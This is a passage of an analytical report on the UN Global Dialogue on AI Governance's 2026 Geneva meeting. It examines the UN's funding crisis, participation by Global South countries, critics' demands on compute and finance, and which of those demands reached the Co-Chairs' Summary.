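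On 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before António Guterres's term ends, the Security Council had still not agreed on who will succeed him as Secretary-General, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). There were seven candidates in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*). As permanent members of the Council, the United States and China can each veto any candidate. Even a Secretary-General who takes office on time, on 1 January, will have only four months to prepare for the New York session.

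The UN is also short of cash. Days before the Geneva meeting, its finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned, "We don't have cash beyond August." The United States then owed about $2 billion from previous years and China about $430 million for 2026, The Hitavada reported. On 30 June the Assembly had suspended a rule that made the UN return unspent money to its members even when they had never paid it in. This eased the shortage, but severe problems remained, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026).

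In October, India said members owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and another $4.1 billion for peacekeeping (Rao 2026, *India concerned over UN liquidity, high arrears*). The regular budget figure is lower than what the United States alone owed in July, so either some members had paid or the two counts include different debts. The UN had already abolished about 2,900 posts at the start of the year, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). For 2027, Guterres has proposed cutting the budget by a further $40.8 million, or 1.2%, and abolishing or downgrading more posts. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) says that such savings will not end the cash shortage unless members pay on time.

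These cuts matter to the Dialogue because it has no budget of its own and relies on staff with other duties. The Geneva meeting already depended on very few people. Ambassador Tammsaar thanked three members of his team who had worked on it for 249 days, and López described both countries' missions as quite small. Drafting common definitions requires specialists who can spend months comparing rulebooks line by line, though it doesn't require a data centre.

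Some of this work would continue even if the Dialogue ended. Japan and ASEAN can finish their comparison without the UN, and the EU will keep writing rules that foreign companies have to follow. Countries outside any such coalition have the most to lose, because they would have to adopt standards that others had written or do without them.

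## Having a seat at the table and having influence

A country that does not want to live by standards set by other countries needs influence over those standards, and an invitation to a meeting is only a start. As the Dialogue opened, António Guterres said it gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time, according to the ITU. A government with a seat may still not get a real hearing, and even if it does, the written outcome may include none of its proposals. Any proposal that is included may still leave the United States, China and the largest AI companies free to carry on as before.

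In its account of the Dialogue, the United Nations defines inclusion as a genuine opportunity to contribute and to see those contributions "reflected in outcomes". The Geneva meeting did best on attendance and less well at giving people a hearing. Only some of the main demands reached the text, and there is no sign that the United States or China has changed course because of the meeting.

### Who was present

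Before the Dialogue, most countries had no part in the main international efforts to govern AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's September 2024 report, compared the membership of several such initiatives and found that seven UN members belonged to all of them, 68 to only some, and 118 to none.

Geneva was far more inclusive than the earlier initiatives. Only 75 countries had taken part in any of them, so at least 88 of the 163 delegations in Geneva, or slightly fewer if the 163 include observers, came from the 118 countries that had taken part in none. That is about three-quarters of those countries.

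Morocco's ambassador to the UN cited the same figures before the meeting and said the "majority of humanity" was absent from the rooms where others write the rules, according to iAfrica's *Morocco’s UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance ahead of Geneva*. The 118 countries are a majority of the world's countries but probably don't hold a majority of its people, since China, India, Indonesia and Brazil all belong to the G20, which has had its own AI principles since 2019.

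Guterres's "for the first time" is also too strong. According to the United Nations, all UNESCO members have adopted the agency's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The General Assembly also passed resolutions on AI in 2024. The Dialogue adds a regular meeting on governing AI that every UN member may attend.

The United States stayed away when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025. The day before, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Nine months later, his office sent Katie Strickland to speak in Geneva. The United States was therefore present at the meeting, so Aneja and Gupta are wrong to criticise its absence, though their description of the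 country as "peripheral" is fair.

Attendance also depends on money and visas. The Dialogue's secretariat selected people from developing countries for travel support. The ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry provided this support in money or in kind. The UN's list of these contributors includes no AI company and neither of the two leading AI powers. In a read-out published by the Global Network Initiative, five civil society coalitions asked the UN to help people whose voices they consider essential, especially those from the Global South, get visas for future sessions.

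Every UN member has a standing invitation, but everyone else has to register for each session. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide to the process, warns that taking part once does not guarantee a place the next time.

### The UN Foundation's case for an equal seat

The UN Foundation, an American charity that supports the UN but is not part of it, wants the UN to lead on AI governance because no other forum is open to all governments. Claire Melamed, its vice-president for AI and digital cooperation, made this argument in an interview at India's AI summit in February 2026. Devex's *Mind the AI gap* reports her saying that over 100 countries have no place in forums such as the G7 and G20.

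The United Nations Foundation had gathered ambassadors, UN officials, experts and companies in New York earlier that month. One of the hosts was Jihoon Cha, the South Korean ambassador who will co-chair the 2027 Dialogue. The foundation's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), describes the UN as the only forum where all countries have an equal seat.

Participants in New York said that the Dialogue's credibility would depend on concrete results, even small ones. They also asked for help with diplomacy. If a small country has one diplomat in New York covering AI, trade and climate, that person may attend every meeting on AI and still have no time to draft a proposal or find allies for it.

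The United Nations Foundation summary addresses concentration more directly than the Dialogue's mandate does. It lists "power concentration and infrastructure" among the priorities for the Dialogue and presents the UN as a place to explore shared infrastructure that no country could build alone. Participants expected the most important future divide to be between countries that can shape AI and those that can only consume what others develop.

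The foundation therefore treats an equal seat as a means to an end. The seat gives each government the same right to attend, but a government with no engineers to advise its delegation will find that right harder to use.

### Who got a hearing

The United States and Nepal each had three minutes to speak in the plenary, but the United States had more influence. A change in American export policy can decide whether a country gets its chips, so other governments have to listen to American officials, while they can ignore Nepal without losing anything.

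According to the United Nations Foundation, the Dialogue's chairs said at the February meeting that they wanted to avoid plenaries made up purely of speeches. The government plenaries in Geneva still consisted mostly of speeches. A minister could put a complaint on record, but the American and Chinese representatives did not have to answer it.

Smaller countries did better in the thematic discussions, partly because some of them held co-chair roles. Senegal's minister co-chaired the session on AI divides, and Costa Rica's minister co-chaired the one on safe AI, where she could present a five-part plan. The call for these roles drew 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to a letter from the two chairs published by the United Nations (2026). Each of the four discussions had one co-chair from a government and one from outside government, so there were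 eight places, or about one for every 25 applicants.

Being on a speaking list did not guarantee that someone would speak either. In the session on AI divides, several of the listed non-government speakers were missing when the moderator called them, and the first panel had no government member until the moderator invited one. The civil society coalitions later asked the UN to tell speakers explicitly when it lists them and to settle panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Some of the missing speakers may therefore not have known they were due to speak.

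The coalitions also complain in the Global Network Initiative read-out that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part, and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. The day after the Dialogue, 180 people discussed its results at the UN's Geneva headquarters, but only 19 represented governments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

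Participants in that meeting concluded that AI governance forums had created places to talk but had not shown how people's contributions affect the outcome. The UN publishes the written submissions, so anyone can read what a research group in Nairobi proposed, but the group may not know whether the chairs considered its proposal, rejected it or never reached it. Publishing the main proposals with a line on what happened to each would take little work and would let contributors see where they had failed to persuade.

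### What the critics asked for

The South Centre (2026), a Geneva-based policy organisation of developing countries, argued in its written submission that AI already affects most countries of the Global South but that they remain largely unable to influence it. It wanted them to help set the agenda as well as speak to it. A session on market power, for example, would have put suppliers' behaviour ahead of what poorer countries lack.

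The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) sets out seven priorities. They include money for infrastructure through the proposed Global Fund for AI, a real part in setting standards and safety tests, and treatment of a country's training data as a sovereign resource, so that the country controls its use and shares in the benefits. The South Centre wanted "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". For example, a promise of $20 million for 500 chips in four named countries by the end of 2028, with a published audit, would meet that standard, while a promise to support AI in Africa would not.

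The South Centre also wanted governments to make technology transfer mandatory, which the Dialogue has no power to do. A government can still require it as a condition of purchase, but a small buyer has little leverage over a company whose chips are sold out.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of 45 civil society organisations, and the Global South Alliance, a network of 26, went further in a joint statement. They said AI had strengthened "neocolonial structures of development", according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issue a joint statement*. They asked for a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as social scoring and remote biometric recognition, and for a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations. They also proposed a "CERN for AI", a central hub and network of research centres that would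 give public computing power to researchers and innovators from developing countries.

The coalitions borrowed another demand from climate agreements, the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all countries share a duty to act, but those that did more to cause the problem and have more money must do more to solve it. Applied to AI, it would require richer countries to make binding commitments to pay for infrastructure and models in the South.

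Climate negotiators can start from each country's emissions. AI has no agreed equivalent, but shares of computing power would be one candidate. If governments divided the cost of a $3 billion fund by each country's share of the AI compute acquired since 2022, the United States would pay about $2.2 billion, China $300 million and everyone else the remaining $500 million or so. A US administration that rejects global governance of AI is very unlikely to accept such a formula.

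Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, addressed both the UN and African governments. Its *Embedding justice from Geneva to South Africa, the Sahel and onwards* (2026) reports that its speaker in Geneva, Chetty, said current approaches to AI governance deepen inequality and extract value from communities without giving them benefits or control. The first of her four recommendations was a common foundation for AI governance that starts from human rights law and also covers economic and social justice.

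*Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, by the think tank Research ICT Africa, urges African governments to arrive at the Dialogue with a coordinated position based on the African Union's AI strategy, instead of bargaining individually with stronger powers about data, minerals and infrastructure. It also recommends independent oversight at home, because many states both regulate AI and use it. For example, a ministry that buys software to screen welfare claims should not be the only body that hears complaints about the software.

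Aneja and Gupta wanted evidence from affected communities to count as much as evidence from scientists and governments. They proposed formal ways for it to shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. They also proposed permanent regional meetings, with their own mandate and resources, instead of single consultations before each global session. Regional meetings would be easier to reach than Geneva or New York, but they would need funding, and the UN is cutting posts.

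Among these critics, the South Centre wants more AI in developing countries on fairer terms, while Aneja and Gupta question whether more AI is a benefit at all. Governments mostly side with the South Centre. Danish's *Why is the Global South optimistic about Artificial Intelligence?* found that, in speeches at the UN in September 2026, countries of the Global South remained much more positive about AI's potential than its critics were.

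### Whether this was a first real chance

Tanner and colleagues report more enthusiasm at a 23 July discussion of the summer's summits, where more than one participant described Geneva as the first genuine opportunity for Global South governments to shape global AI governance. The discussion was anonymous, so it is not clear who said this or how many agreed. Other participants found the Geneva meeting abstract and the path ahead unclear.

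The co-chairs had similar hopes. Ambassador López said on the first day that many member states had been eager to "finally have a say", according to the United Nations transcript. Ambassador Tammsaar wanted Geneva to spark "AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. He was referring to the 1945 conference where governments negotiated the UN Charter. The Dialogue was still far from such a moment, because the Charter is a treaty and governments in Geneva negotiated nothing.

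Developing countries had some influence before 2026. China and the Group of 77 had used the General Assembly to put capacity-building on the UN's agenda. But most developing countries had no regular forum on AI governance, and the Geneva dialogue gave them one. The enthusiasts are therefore right about the opportunity. The critics may also be right in their main complaint, that it has not yet produced commitments from those with power over AI.

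### Which demands reached the Co-Chairs' Summary

The two chairs wrote the Summary themselves, so no government could add or remove a sentence. Its most important part is a list of four areas where they saw "emerging convergence". The table compares the main demands with the wording of those four areas, as UN ODET reproduces it.

| Demand | Who made it | What the chairs wrote in the four areas | Result |
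|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Many developing countries, the South Centre | Computing power is one of several "persistent divides" | Kept |
| Capacity as well as access | Egypt, the South Centre | AI's promise depends on building both | Kept |
| Money for infrastructure | Botswana, the South Centre | "Sustained investment" is essential, with no amount or payer | Softened |
| Technology transfer or cheaper access | Bangladesh, the South Centre | "Access to relevant technologies and resources", on no stated terms | Softened |
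| An end to concentration in two countries | Saudi Arabia, Algeria | Divides affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI | Softened, with neither country named |
| The Global Fund for AI | Bangladesh, Nepal, Botswana, Pakistan, Zimbabwe | Nothing | Left out |
| Co-ownership of models and compute | Pakistan | Nothing | Left out |
| Bans on the most harmful uses | Civil society coalitions | A general call to respect human rights throughout AI's life cycle | Left out |

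The demands that survived were those that required nothing specific of anyone. A government can agree that investment is essential without offering any. The longer account of the discussions also includes calls for greater investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, according to CADE, but recording these calls does not commit anyone to meeting them.

The chairs went slightly beyond their mandate on compute. According to the United Nations page on the Dialogue's themes, the Assembly had asked it to discuss building capacity in high-performance computing "and related skills" in developing countries. A donor could meet that aim by teaching engineers to use a supercomputer in Switzerland. The chairs listed computing power itself among the gaps, which gave developing countries a better basis for requesting machines or computing time.

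The chairs' wording on concentration is weaker than what governments had already accepted in the Global Digital Compact, which acknowledged that capacity and market power were concentrated. The chairs wrote instead of divides that "continue to shape" what countries can do, without identifying who is on the stronger side. Chatham House names the United States and China at the start of its comment on the meeting.

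The difference probably arose because the chairs were looking for points that participants broadly shared, and neither the United States nor China was likely to endorse a complaint about its own dominance. The chairs came closest to that complaint in their fourth area of convergence, that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, which both countries can accept without giving up any chips.

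The Global Fund did a little better outside the four areas. The United Nations includes it in a list of new initiatives, but reports that Guterres only "pressed for" it, whereas he announced the child safety pledge and the network of AI centres.

Governments still got more of what they wanted than other participants did. Capacity-building, their first priority in the consultations, appears in two of the four areas. Safety was the first priority of most other groups, but none of the four areas deals with the safety of the most advanced models. The chairs did single out the protection of children and wrote that people must weigh AI's opportunities against its risks.

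The civil society coalitions had asked for much more. They wanted the chairs to adopt a precautionary approach as the baseline for AI, to state that international human rights law already applies to it, and to list uses that governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance and systems that enable lethal force. Military AI was outside the mandate, so the request about lethal force had little chance.

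### What a non-binding text can change

Non-binding texts sometimes lead to institutions. The UN AI Advisory Body could not bind governments, but its September 2024 report recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, which needed little from governments, and the General Assembly created both within a year. The report also recommended a global fund for AI, a more expensive proposal, and more than two years later the fund still has no money.

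The Summary will probably have the same uneven effect. Diplomats can reuse its wording in later negotiations, starting with the review of the Global Digital Compact. Those who want the review to mention computing power can now point out that the chairs of a meeting with 163 delegations listed it among the gaps. An official in Lilongwe can quote the same line when applying to a development bank. Research ICT Africa argues that such norms let states agree on what to expect of one another without a treaty, and compares the Dialogue's agenda-setting power with that of the Internet Governance Forum.

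The Summary gives nobody a right to chips or money. According to Danish, countries of the Global South were still asking for fairer access, a share of the benefits, finance and capacity-building in September 2026. A donor could have promised support in the two months after the Dialogue, but a new fund or data centre would take longer to set up.

Many members of Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models after the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Tanner and colleagues. They are seeking it through their ties with the United States, which can provide it. Participants in the July discussion thought China had done more for capacity-building through open model releases than through diplomatic commitments. In both cases, the decisions that affect a country's access to AI are made outside the UN.

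A speaker at the same discussion thought the UN could most plausibly act like an orchestra's conductor, coordinating the players but not writing new music. But musicians have agreed to follow their conductor, whereas the United States has said it will not accept central direction. Participants agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances.

Developing countries will have more control over the text in New York in May 2027, because governments are to seek agreement on it. They will be able to propose wording on finance or concentration and insist on a reply. But the United States and China will also be able to object, which they could not do with the chairs' own summary from Geneva. A text that both countries accept would carry more weight than that summary, but may well contain less about finance and concentration.

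Small countries can improve their chances of having influence by agreeing on wording beforehand. *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (Sidgel, 2026), an account by a Nepali participant in the Dialogue, urges governments of the Global South to settle common positions before May. Africa's 54 UN members, for example, could submit one agreed paragraph on access to compute, which other governments would have to accept, amend or explain refusing. Separate three-minute speeches from each member would instead give the chairs 162 minutes of overlapping requests.

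The Group of 77 is the obvious bloc for this, but it negotiates jointly with China, so it is unlikely to propose a text that names China as part of the problem. An African Union position would avoid that difficulty, although many African governments also depend on Chinese technology and finance.
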